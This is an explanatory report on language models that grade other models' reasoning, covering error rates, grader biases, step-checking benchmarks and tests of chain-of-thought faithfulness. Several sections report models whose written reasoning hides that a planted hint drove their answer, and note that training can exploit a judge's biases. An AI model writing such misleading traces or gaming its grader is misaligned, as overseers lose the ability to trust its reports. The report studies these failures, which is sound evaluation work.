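# Language models as graders of reasoning: self-preference, leniency and checks against human judgment

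## What a judge model is and how its errors are counted

A judge model, or judge, is a language model that grades the output of another language model. A language model is a program that learns to write text by training on large amounts of it; ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Developers use judges because human grading is slow and expensive, and ordinary software can't grade free text. The judge's grade, such as a pass or a fail, is called its verdict.

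Much of what judges now grade is reasoning, the intermediate steps that current models usually write out before they answer. These steps make up the reasoning trace, or trace for short. A trace can be three lines of arithmetic or a proof several pages long.

### Why people grade the steps

Checking only the final answer is a quick way to mark a maths problem, but it misses faulty methods that happen to give the right answer. For example, someone might simplify 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the 6 on top and the 6 underneath. The answer is right, but the method is invalid, because it also turns 12/24 into 1/4 when 12/24 equals 1/2. Apart from trivial cases like 10/20, crossing out a shared digit works for only four fractions below one with two-digit numerators and denominators (16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98).

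Models make mistakes of this kind. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a small model whose training had rewarded only right answers, and found six ways in which it reached them by unsound working. One is numerical coincidence, which they illustrate with the 16/64 cancellation. Another is applying operations without checking that they are allowed, such as dividing by $x$ without ruling out $x = 0$. A third is the "miracle step", where the correct result appears after working that doesn't lead to it.

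Larger models also reached correct answers through unsound steps, but less often. The team tested them on 32 questions for which all of the small model's correct answers had relied on faulty reasoning. GPT-5 answered 29 correctly, but 4 of those answers relied on unsound steps. The same was true of 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates are probably well above those for ordinary questions, because the team chose questions that invite shortcuts. All of these models date from 2025.

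Sometimes a model makes an arithmetic error, but a later step keeps it from affecting the answer. In a case from *LogiNumSynth* (2025), a model got 26047 instead of 25913. The next step took the smaller of −69 and a large positive number computed from that result, so the answer was −69 either way.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites earlier work that put the gap between right answers and right reasoning at about 16 percentage points, and finds that the gap shrinks in the best and largest models. Checking answers may therefore become less misleading as models improve, at least on problems that have an answer to check. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* that many problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad ask for a proof and have no short answer, and that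 where a short answer exists, guessing it is often much easier than deriving it.

### One call to a judge

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, write the input to a judge as $P = (I, Q, R)$: instructions, question and response. For reasoning, people often add a reference solution, which is a correct solution to compare the trace with, and a marking scheme, which lists what earns or loses credit (papers often call it a rubric). For the fraction, the whole input could look like this:

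- Instructions: read the working, decide whether every step is valid, explain briefly, and end with "pass" or "fail".
- Question: simplify 16/64.
- Trace: cancel the 6 in the numerator with the 6 in the denominator, which leaves 1/4.
- Reference solution: divide numerator and denominator by 16, which gives 1/4.
- Marking scheme: the reduction must divide top and bottom by a common factor; a right answer without this earns nothing.

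The judge receives all of this as one piece of text. It writes a reply, often a short explanation followed by the verdict, and a program extracts the verdict. Here the correct verdict is "fail". Having the reference solution doesn't guarantee that verdict, because the trace and the reference both end in 1/4, and a judge that compared only their last lines would pass the trace.

Extracting the verdict from a judge's output can also fail. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested twelve judges in *PRIMEAPE*, and only 76.9% of the outputs followed the requested format exactly. A program that accepted looser formatting recovered 90.5% of the verdicts. The losses were concentrated in the small models.

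Real calls to grade proofs have the same parts but are longer. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) ask judges to grade proofs from 0 to 7 on problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The first problem fixes positive integers $k$ and $d$ and asks for a proof that, for every large enough odd $n$, all the digits of $n^k$ in base $2n$ exceed $d$. In the Full setting, the judge receives this problem, the candidate's proof, a reference solution that opens with a concrete bound ($N = 2^{k-1}(d+1)$), and a marking scheme that awards, for example, one point for a closed formula for each digit. In the Blind setting, it receives only the problem and the candidate's proof, so it has to work out what a correct proof needs. The extra material helped on average, but some smaller models did worse with it. The researchers found that these models often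 failed to follow the reference solution and made things up instead.

### Forms of verdict and their uses

Verdicts come in four common forms.

- Pass or fail, on the whole trace.
- A score. Olympiad grading runs from 0 to 7, and some graders collapse it: Luong and colleagues use four categories worth 7, 6, 1 and 0 points.
- A pairwise choice. The judge sees two outputs for the same question and names the better one, or declares a tie.
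- The place of the first faulty step, or a mark for each step.

A prompt printed in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) shows how step marks work. The problem is to find 15% of 80. Step 1 converts 15% to 0.15, step 2 multiplies and gets 120 (it should be 12), and step 3 gives 120 as the answer. The verdict given in the prompt is +1, −1, −1. The prompt's writer chose to mark step 3 wrong even though it only repeats the result of step 2. A judge that reports only the first faulty step returns "step 2" and doesn't have to decide how to mark repeated errors.

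What we can conclude from a verdict depends on its form. A pairwise choice shows only which of two traces the judge prefers, and both may be wrong. Step marks and whole-trace marks can also differ greatly for the same work. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), people labelled 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to hard maths problems. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout.

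These verdicts were first used in benchmarks, the standard test sets on which developers compare models. Luong and colleagues built a judge for their benchmark of 60 proof problems. Across 14 models, the average grade it gave each model correlated strongly with the average from human experts, at 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. It was less reliable on single proofs, where it sometimes missed a high-level logical error or penalized a correct but unusual argument. The team used human grades for its main proof results and advises others to keep having people check individual grades.

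Judges also supply rewards in training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever scores well, so a judge that scores traces can steer the model towards sound working. Mang and colleagues did this with a marking scheme for each problem, and miracle steps became 71% rarer than under training on answers alone. But training can also reinforce a judge's biases, including those that would add only a little noise to a benchmark. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) describes biases as particularly worrying in this role, because a model in training may exploit them without getting any better at the task.

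The newest use of judge models is reviewing agent transcripts, which few people want to read by the thousand. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a code editor, and its transcript is the log of what it did. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes a judge that reviewed the code, script outputs and data pipelines of five agents and raised 23 flags for misuse of test data. A judge can also miss most problems. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), human reviewers read every transcript in a test set for a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. The built-in judge had caught well under a quarter of the systematic problems they confirmed.

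### The 2023 result and the known biases

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the practice its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model), and much of its popularity. The researchers wrote 80 two-part questions, on subjects from creative writing to maths, and collected answers from six chat models. Then 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers, and so did GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time. Leaving ties out, GPT-4 agreed with a human grader 85% of the time, and two human graders agreed with each other 81% of the time. Counting ties, the figures were 66% and 63%. When someone's choice differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed that person GPT-4's verdict. People called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%.

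This finding gave judge models credibility, but it concerns which chat answers people prefer. The same paper's results on correctness were less encouraging. On ten maths questions, with each pair of answers shown in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. Telling it to solve the problem first cut that to 6, and showing it a reference solution it had generated separately cut it to 3. GPT-4 could solve at least some of these questions when asked directly, but the wrong answers it was shown misled it. Twenty trials on a 2023 model are weak evidence about current models.

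Judges also respond to features unrelated to quality. The best known are position, length and style, along with a judge's preference for its own output. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 kept its verdict in only 65% of cases when they swapped the order of two very similar answers. This bias is mostly much smaller in strong judges. Mikhailov and colleagues tested twelve judges, which on average chose whichever answer came first in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons and whichever came second in 4.2%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro the figures were 2.2% and 1.1%. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and measured how far the first slot's share of wins was from one half. The difference ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for the small Qwen 3 8B, even though Qwen's verdicts were almost perfectly consistent when it was asked again. The evidence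 on length is mixed. The judges in the twelve-judge study chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time, against 60.2% for people, and Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measured each judge's lean, which is the share of verdicts for one version minus the share for the other. With answers padded to nearly three times their length, Llama 3.3 70B leaned towards the longer version by 0.44 and Claude Sonnet 4 towards the shorter one by 0.12. Style had a larger effect for most of his five judges. When the same content appeared in plain prose and with headings and bullet points, they leaned towards the formatted version by 0.10 (GPT-4o) to 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro). On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

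### Counting the errors

Evaluating a judge requires comparing its verdicts with the truth, which in practice means the verdicts of qualified people. Suppose a judge grades 1,000 traces, 700 sound and 300 flawed, and passes 98% of the sound ones and 40% of the flawed ones.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound traces | 686 | 14 | 700 |
| Flawed traces | 120 | 180 | 300 |
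| Total | 806 | 194 | 1,000 |

The false-pass rate is the share of flawed traces that the judge passes, here 120 of 300, or 40%. The false-fail rate is the share of sound traces that the judge fails, here 14 of 700, or 2%. Some papers call these the leniency rate and the harshness rate. In a wider sense, leniency means giving more credit than qualified people give the same work. The base rate is the share of sound traces in the set, here 70%.

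The judge is right on 686 + 180 = 866 traces, or 86.6%. But anyone who reads only its verdicts will conclude that 80.6% of the traces are sound, when only 70% are, and about one in seven of the traces it passed is flawed. The percentage of correct verdicts also doesn't show whether the judge is too lenient or too strict. A judge that passed 14 flawed traces and failed 120 sound ones would also be right 86.6% of the time, but it would pass only 59.4% of the traces.

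There is a second problem with the 86.6%. A judge that passed everything without reading it would be right 70% of the time on this set. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two graders, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each grader says "pass". Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the example the judge passes 80.6% of the traces and the truth is 70%, so chance agreement is

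$$p_e = 0.806 \times 0.70 + 0.194 \times 0.30 \approx 0.622$$

and kappa is $(0.866 - 0.622)/(1 - 0.622)$, or about 0.65. The judge that passes everything gets a kappa of 0.

Kappa also depends on the base rate, so it isn't a fixed property of a judge. Suppose the same judge, with the same two error rates, grades a harder set in which only 300 of the 1,000 traces are sound. It passes 574 traces, for an apparent pass rate of 57.4%, nearly double the true 30%. It is right on 71.4% of the traces, and kappa drops to about 0.46. A high false-pass rate causes the most errors when most of the work is bad, so a single agreement figure from an easy set is a poor guide to agreement on a hard one. The two error rates are more useful, provided that they hold steady from one set to the next.

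For comparison, Luong and colleagues publish a real table of this kind for a judge with a much easier task, matching final answers against known ones. The judge passed 1 of 275 wrong answers and failed 8 of 525 right ones, which gives a false-pass rate of 0.4%, a false-fail rate of 1.5% and a kappa of about 0.98.

For the same reason, published agreement figures can overstate how well a judge agrees with people. Norman and colleagues found that a judge with 85% agreement on the 2023 question set (MT-Bench) has a kappa of only about 0.48, and that the gap between the two figures was similar for all 21 judges. Correcting for chance can't explain the whole gap, because 85% agreement on a two-way choice with evenly split labels would give a kappa of 0.70. The 85% excludes pairs that people called a tie, but the kappa apparently includes them, so much of the gap probably comes from judges and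 people disagreeing about ties.

Plain kappa treats a 6 in place of a 7 as no better than a 0 in place of a 7, so for scores on a scale researchers use a weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. Ospanov and colleagues report this measure for their olympiad proofs. Two experts who graded the same 48 solutions had a weighted kappa of 0.76 with each other. In the main comparison of 14 models, no judge reached 0.70 even when given the reference solution and the marking scheme, and the highest kappa without them was 0.53. The 48 solutions cover only six problems. The researchers also planted the errors themselves, so natural mistakes might be easier or harder to catch.

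## What the verdict is about: answer, steps, proof or faithfulness

A request to "grade this reasoning" can mean at least four things:

- The answer: is it right?
- The steps: does each one follow from what came before?
- The argument as a whole: is it complete, or does it skip a case or assume something it needed to prove?
- The trace as a report: does it reveal what actually led the model to its answer?

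Researchers call the last property faithfulness. Unlike the others, it concerns the model as well as the text. A trace can receive a different grade for each of the four properties, so a "pass" means little unless the prompt specifies which one the judge should grade.

### Hard cases

Crossing out the sixes in 16/64 gives the right answer, 1/4, but the step is invalid. A trace that shows this step could still be faithful, if the model did get 1/4 that way.

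False starts are harder to classify. Suppose a model must prove that $n^2 + n$ is even for every whole number $n$, and writes:

1. $n^2$ is always even.
2. That is false, because $3^2 = 9$. Factor the expression instead.
3. $n^2 + n = n(n+1)$.
4. Of two consecutive whole numbers one is even, so the product is even.

Steps 3 and 4 are a complete proof. A judge that grades the proof should pass it, but a judge that looks for the first faulty step could reasonably return step 1. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used a panel of models to list the defects in raw traces averaging about 13,000 tokens (words or parts of words). One of its defect types is an error that the model that wrote the trace corrects and that affects nothing later. Other graders might ignore such an error, so a judge's instructions need to cover it.

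A trace can also contain only valid steps and still misreport where the answer came from. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) reports a case in which Llama 3.1 8B wrongly answered E to a multiple-choice maths question. When the researchers suggested B, the right answer, the model wrote a clean derivation of B and never mentioned the suggestion. Someone who read only that derivation would have no reason to doubt it.

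| Trace | Answer right? | Every step valid? | Argument complete? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 | Yes | No | No | Possibly |
| Proof after a false start | Yes | Not if the withdrawn step counts | Yes | Possibly |
| Derivation of the suggested answer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not |

Right answers with faulty steps are common on hard problems. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts check solutions by open models. Among solutions with correct final answers, the experts found an error in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems and 51.8% of those to the hardest olympiad set.

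In a newer study by Wang and colleagues, Nemotron 3 Super, an open model from NVIDIA, got the right answer in 1,536 of 1,920 attempts at problems from AIME 2026, an American maths competition. The panel flagged at least one defect in 505 of those 1,536, about a third. But no human checked these flags, and many concern minor slips. Fatal defects averaged 0.17 per trace when the answer was right and 2.31 when it was wrong.

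### Naming the first faulty step

ProcessBench turned step-level grading into a standard test. It has 3,400 solutions to maths problems, each split into steps. The judge must return the number of the earliest faulty step, or −1 if there is none.

One of the problems is to find the whole number $n$ between 0 and 180 with $\cos n^\circ = \cos 568^\circ$. The solution subtracts 360 and correctly gets $\cos 208^\circ$. It then uses the rule $\cos\theta = \cos(180^\circ - \theta)$, which is false because the right-hand side equals $-\cos\theta$, and gets $\cos 28^\circ$. The right answer is 152. The correct verdict is the step that introduces the false rule.

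The benchmark stops at the first error because graders can reasonably disagree about later steps that follow correctly from a wrong result. Experts can disagree about the first error too. Zheng and colleagues asked three experts to label each solution and added up to two more until three agreed. They threw out about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three experts agreed, so the remaining cases are probably clearer than average.

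The score combines two accuracies:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_{\text{flawed}}\,a_{\text{sound}}}{a_{\text{flawed}} + a_{\text{sound}}}$$

Here $a_{\text{flawed}}$ is the share of flawed solutions for which the judge names exactly the right step, and $a_{\text{sound}}$ is the share of sound solutions it passes. A judge with 60% on the flawed solutions and 90% on the sound ones scores 72. A judge that passes everything scores 0, regardless of how many solutions are sound.

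In 2024 GPT-4o scored 61.9 on the test and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, scored 87.9. The test is now too easy if models only have to notice that a solution contains an error. *OPV* (2025) reports that most models that reason at length score above 90 on that task, though most open-source reasoning models still had trouble finding where the error was. *OPV* attributes the high scores to the solutions, which came from models that didn't reason at length and made more elementary mistakes. Wang and colleagues add that the problems had been public for years, so a judge may have seen them and their solutions in training.

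*Hard2Verify* is a harder successor. Its 80 problems come from recent olympiads, and most have no short answer to check. The solutions come from the best models of 2025. The annotators graded more strictly, marking a step wrong if it rested on an earlier error or cited a result without justifying it properly. At naming the first error, Llama 3.3 70B dropped from 58.0 on ProcessBench to 2.5, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a model trained to grade steps, dropped from 78.3 to 37.3. The best judge, GPT-5, reached 69.7, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 52.5.

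The wording of the task also affects scores. When the researchers asked for a verdict on every step and worked out the first error from those verdicts, GPT-5 rose to 75.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 62.8, but ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B fell from 45.2 to 33.6. The researchers suggest that labelling each step makes a capable judge read more closely.

Wang and colleagues produced the 2026 scores on *Hard2Verify* by scoring judges on every step, not only the first error. Scores on this measure run higher, so they aren't comparable with the 69.7. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 73.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 71.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 69.5. Opus 4.6 caught only 62.5% of the faulty steps, against 82.8% for GPT-5.4. Newer models have since replaced all of these and may do better.

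The lower scores may partly reflect the prompt. Wang and colleagues told the judge to list specific defects and discard vague ones. With the benchmark's simpler prompt, the older Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 83.1 on the same task in 2025. Gemini seems unlikely to have become that much worse at checking proofs in one generation, so the longer prompt probably made the newer model more reluctant to flag a step. The team reports results for both prompts only for GPT-5.4, which scored 1.4 points lower with the longer prompt. With the simpler one it scored 85.3, about the same as GPT-5 the year before (85.8).

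Results on competition maths may also overstate how well the judges grade reasoning in general. On DeltaBench, which contains long traces on science, code and general reasoning as well as maths, Opus 4.6 scored 58.4.

### Noticing an error and finding it

A judge can correctly detect that a trace contains an error but point to the wrong step. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) measures the difference between detecting and locating errors by planting them in 450 solutions in which human annotators had approved every step. A language model rewrote one step from the middle of each solution so that it no longer followed, for example by changing "add $19x$" to "subtract $19x$", and the other steps stayed the same. Mittal and Arike asked three judges to find the inconsistent step or report that there was none. They also ran the judges on the original solutions.

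| Judge | Flagged an altered trace | Named the right step | Flagged an intact trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.4% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 94.2% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

The high scores in the first column overstate how well the judges detect errors. A judge that flagged every trace would score 100% there, and the last column shows that these judges flagged around half of the traces with nothing wrong in them. Some of their hits on the altered traces must therefore be luck, where the judge flagged a harmless step in a trace that happened to contain a planted error somewhere else. The judges also tended to point too early, by 0.4 to 1.2 steps on average, which fits the idea that they stop at the first step that looks suspicious.

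False alarms matter more when errors are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 traces contain an error. At the rates in the table, o4-mini would flag 94 of those and 364 of the 900 sound traces, so about four in five of its flags would be false alarms.

The ranking changed in an easier version of the task, where the judge saw one step and everything before it and only had to decide whether the step followed. DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most planted errors, 94.7%, but it also rejected 29.6% of the sound steps. o4-mini caught 92.0% of the errors and rejected 10.4% of the sound steps, which makes it the better judge for most purposes. It did better on steps full of symbols than on steps written in plain words, where a wrong claim can still sound plausible.

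How often judges raise false alarms probably depends on the prompt and the material. Mittal and Arike used a single prompt per task, and all three of their judges are models from 2025 or earlier. On *Hard2Verify*, the weaker judges had the opposite problem and accepted nearly every step.

### Missing steps

Completeness is harder to grade than the steps, because the judge has to notice what is missing. *Hard2Verify* describes two cases in which Seed-OSS-36B accepted work that human graders marked wrong. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim about polynomials but proved it for a single input. In the other, Claude Sonnet 4 split a proof into cases and left one out. In both, the written steps don't cover everything the conclusion needs, but the benchmark's annotators marked the step itself as wrong, so the boundary between "invalid step" and "incomplete argument" is partly a convention.

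Mittal and Arike tested completeness by deleting between 10% and 70% of the middle steps from their approved solutions. Judges scored each solution from 0 to 4 for whether the essential reasoning was present. With 70% of the middle steps gone, the judges' average scores were 2.9 to 3.3, while the reference score was 2.2. The judges were also poor at telling which solutions had lost more. The best correlation with the reference scores was 0.33, where 1 would mean the same ranking.

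These figures call for caution because the reference scores came from GPT-4.1, which was also one of the three judges, and not from people. GPT-4.1 did have the full solution and the list of deleted steps when it produced those scores. Some of the deleted steps were also probably routine, and a competent reader could fill them in. Whether such a gap matters depends on the reader, so a marking scheme for completeness has to specify how much detail a solution needs.

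Mittal and Arike call both of their measures "faithfulness", but in this report's terms they measure the steps and the completeness of the argument. Neither test can show what led the model to its answer, because planting an error or deleting a step changes only the text.

### Mentioning a hint and depending on it

The usual test of faithfulness gives the model a hint. If the hint changes the answer, a faithful trace should mention the hint's influence. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) shows how much the result depends on who or what judges whether the trace does so.

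The data come from a companion study, *Lie to Me* (2026). Young gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, first without a hint and then with one. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer, which he had picked at random. There were five kinds of text hint:

- sycophancy: a Stanford professor believes the answer is C;
- consistency: the model itself chose C in an earlier conversation;
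- metadata: a tag in the question lists C as the answer key;
- grader: the automatic grading system expects C;
- unethical: someone got into the answer database without permission and found C.

He counted a case as influenced if the model changed its answer and the new answer was the one in the hint. That left 10,276 traces. Three classifiers then decided, for each trace, whether it acknowledged the hint:

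- A keyword search with 38 patterns, such as "the professor suggested", found an acknowledgement in 74.4%.
- A pipeline ran the same search and sent the traces without a match to three judge models, which decided by majority. It found one in 82.6%.
- Claude Sonnet 4, acting as a single judge on every trace, found one in 69.7%.

The disagreement was much larger for some hints than for others.

| Hint | Traces | Pipeline | Sonnet 4 | Kappa |
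|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| Consistency | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
| Unethical | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
| Grader | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |

The pipeline and Sonnet 4 agreed on 56.5% of the traces with sycophancy hints. Given how often each labels a trace "faithful", they would agree on about 54% by chance, which is why kappa is close to zero. The pipeline accepted 883 traces that Sonnet 4 rejected, and the reverse happened only twice.

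The choice of classifier also changed which models looked most faithful. Qwen3.5-27B ranked 1st of 12 with the pipeline (98.9%) but 7th with Sonnet 4 (68.3%), while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from 9th with the pipeline to 3rd with Sonnet 4. A paper that used only one of these classifiers would have attributed its ranking to the models alone.

Young's explanation is that the classifiers measure different things. For example, a trace might report that the professor suggested B, then describe the model's own analysis of the chemistry and conclude that B is right. The keyword search accepts this trace because it contains "professor suggested". Sonnet 4 rejects it because the trace presents the analysis as the reason for the answer and the professor's suggestion as an aside. TheLLM classifier is meant to measure whether the trace presents the answer as depending on the hint, while the keyword search measures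 whether the trace mentions the hint.

Sonnet 4 can also accept a response that keyword matching rejects. One model wrote that answer D best fitted "the expected format". No keyword matched, but Sonnet 4 accepted the phrase as an indirect reference to the metadata tag.

The pipeline's design widens the gap. According to *Lie to Me*, its three judge models received the same instruction as Sonnet 4, to accept a hint only if the answer depended on it. But they never received the traces that the keyword search had already accepted, for which a mention of the hint was enough. The pipeline also cut each trace to 4,000 characters, roughly 1,000 tokens, while the median trace ran from 827 to 3,818 tokens depending on the model, so the judges often received only part of the reasoning.

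Young considers both readings defensible and doesn't call any of the classifiers correct, but the stricter reading seems closer to faithfulness as defined here. In all of these cases the model switched to the hinted answer, which was wrong. If the hint caused the switch, a trace that attributes the answer to the model's own analysis is inaccurate, even if it mentions the professor. But no human labelled the traces, so we don't know how often Sonnet 4 applied this standard correctly.

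The verdict also depends on which text the judge reads. Many reasoning models write a long private trace and then a short answer for the user. In the companion study, a keyword count found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the private traces and 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that short answers leave out most of the reasoning, including the hint. Either way, a judge that sees only the final answer would call many of these models unfaithful even though their private traces mention the hint.

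### Human labels and wrong answers

FaithCoT-Bench is a set of reasoning traces from four models. Human annotators labelled 1,304 of the traces as faithful or unfaithful, so automatic verdicts can be compared with human ones. Angdembay and colleagues used it to compare several automatic signals with a prompted judge, GPT-4o mini. The judge saw the question and the trace but not the correct answer, and scored each trace for unfaithfulness.

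They report results as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unfaithful trace gets a higher score than a randomly chosen faithful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gives 1. The judge scored 0.782, better than any other signal. But a rule that ignores the reasoning and labels a trace unfaithful whenever its answer is wrong scored 0.703, because 69% of the traces that annotators called unfaithful had wrong answers. A detector can therefore score well on unfaithfulness by mostly detecting wrong answers.

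To rule this out, the researchers looked at right and wrong answers separately. The judge scored 0.830 on traces with right answers and 0.679 on traces with wrong ones. The best of the other signals scored between 0.63 and 0.67 on right answers, and none was detectably better than guessing on wrong ones. So the judge picks up something besides correctness, but it is weaker on wrong answers, where most of the unfaithful traces are. There it has to distinguish an honest mistake from a misleading account of one, and both contain bad reasoning.

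GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024 and the researchers tried one prompt, so a current judge might do considerably better. The labels are also uncertain. The annotators probably knew which answers were wrong, and that may have influenced what they called unfaithful. They could not look inside the model, so they too were judging from text.

### Tests that intervene on the model

A good enough judge could assess the answer, the steps and the completeness of the argument by reading the problem and the trace. Reading is not enough to assess faithfulness, because two runs of a model could produce the same derivation word for word, one because the model worked it out and the other because a hint had fixed the answer in advance. A judge that reads only the derivation must treat both the same, so it will be wrong about one of them. To tell them apart, researchers have to change something and see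 whether the model's behaviour changes.

Hint experiments run the model with and without a hint. Comparing the two answers gives evidence of whether the hint changed the answer, so the judge only has to decide whether the trace mentions the hint. But a single pair of runs is weak evidence. Angdembay and colleagues collected traces in which a model got a question wrong without a hint, switched to the right answer with one, and never mentioned the hint. When they ran the same questions again without the hint, the model got 59% of them right, so many of the switches might have happened without it.

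Young turned off random sampling, which reduces this problem. But any change to a prompt can shift an answer, and some answers will shift to the hinted option by chance. Repeating each question many times with and without the hint would give a better estimate of the hint's effect.

Another approach is to delete steps from the trace and see whether the model still gives the same answer. If the answer really came from the steps, removing them should make it less likely. FaithCoT-Bench includes a score of this kind. For a trace with $T$ steps and final answer $a$, it is

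$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\Big|P(a \mid \text{trace}) - P(a \mid \text{trace without step } i)\Big|$$

where $P$ is the probability that the model gives answer $a$. A high score should indicate a faithful trace. Against the human labels it did the opposite: its AUROC for finding unfaithful traces was 0.349, well below guessing. Among traces with right answers, the faithful ones averaged 0.230 and the unfaithful ones 0.405.

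Angdembay and colleagues' explanation is that a model that can solve the problem will fill in a missing step and reach the same answer, so deleting the step changes little. A model that has built its text around a given answer can't recover the answer without that text. The score therefore measures how much the answer depends on the written steps, which is not what the annotators were labelling. Interventions such as deleting steps need checking against other evidence, just as judges do.

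Researchers with access to a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it reads and writes) can also train a simple classifier, called a probe, to look for signs of unfaithfulness in them. On wrong-answer traces from Llama 3.1 8B, a probe scored about 0.67. Its scores were almost unrelated to the judge's, and combining the two gave a modest improvement over the judge alone. This result rests on 144 traces from one model, and the same kind of probe found nothing significant on wrong-answer traces from Qwen 2.5 7B. Only the developer of a closed model can run a probe on it.

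## Whether the judge checks the reasoning or is persuaded by it

Changing a judge's input and watching its output can also show how it works. A judge may pass a trace because it checked the steps or only because it found them plausible, and the verdict is the same either way. Checking a step means working out whether it is true or follows from what came before. A trace that stays on topic, sounds confident and ends in the expected sort of answer can be plausible even if its steps fail that check.

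*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) gives an example in which the question is who the girl in Green Day's "21 Guns" is. The right answer is Lisa Stelly. Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, puts the song on the wrong album, then describes a fan called Amanda Kessel who had a connection with the band, and answers with her name. A judge that checks facts could catch the error about the album, but one that checks only whether the reasoning is consistent would find no fault, because everything after the first mistake is consistent with it.

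Two kinds of experiment can distinguish a judge that checks the reasoning from one that is persuaded by it. Researchers can change either the soundness of a trace or its style, while keeping the other the same. A judge that checks should respond to soundness and ignore style. Mittal and Arike's planted errors, described above, test whether a judge responds to soundness.

Researchers can also have the judge grade the same answer twice, once with the reasoning trace and once without it. A judge that uses the trace as evidence should pass more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones when it sees the trace, while a judge that is merely persuaded by it will pass more of both.

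### The same answer with and without its trace

Tu and colleagues compared ten judges' verdicts on answers shown with and without the reasoning trace. The answers came from three sizes of Qwen3 and the larger DeepSeek-V3.1, on samples from two sets of factual questions and two sets of maths problems. Each judge had to reply with one word, "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise. The researchers counted "certain" as a pass.

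They report wrong answers that the judge passed as a share of all answers, and call this overconfidence. To get the false-pass rate, we have to divide by the share of answers that were wrong:

$$\text{false-pass rate} = \frac{\text{overconfidence}}{1 - \text{accuracy of the answers}}$$

On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, Qwen3-8B got 23.2% right and 76.8% wrong. When the same model judged these answers without the traces, its overconfidence was 38.2%. Dividing this by 76.8% gives a false-pass rate of about 50%. The false-fail rate is calculated the same way, with 23.2% as the denominator. The table gives the converted figures for six of the judges.

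| Judge | False-pass rate, answer only | False-pass rate, with trace | False-fail rate, answer only | False-fail rate, with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| GLM-4-32B | 61% | 83% | 3% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58% | 74% | 6% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

The three weaker judges seem to be persuaded by the reasoning. With the trace, Qwen3-8B passed somewhat more of the right answers, but it also passed 329 of the 384 wrong ones, up from 191 without it. Llama 3.1 70B passed more wrong answers with the traces and no more right ones.

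Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly became stricter when it saw the trace. Its false-fail rate rose from 9% to 44%, but the share of its verdicts that were correct still rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, because three in four answers in the set were wrong. With these error rates, the trace would make Claude's verdicts less accurate on any set where more than about 38% of the answers were right. There is a better case that DeepSeek-V3.1 used the traces as evidence. At its error rates, on a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, 76% of its verdicts would be correct with the trace and 73% without, which is a small gain.

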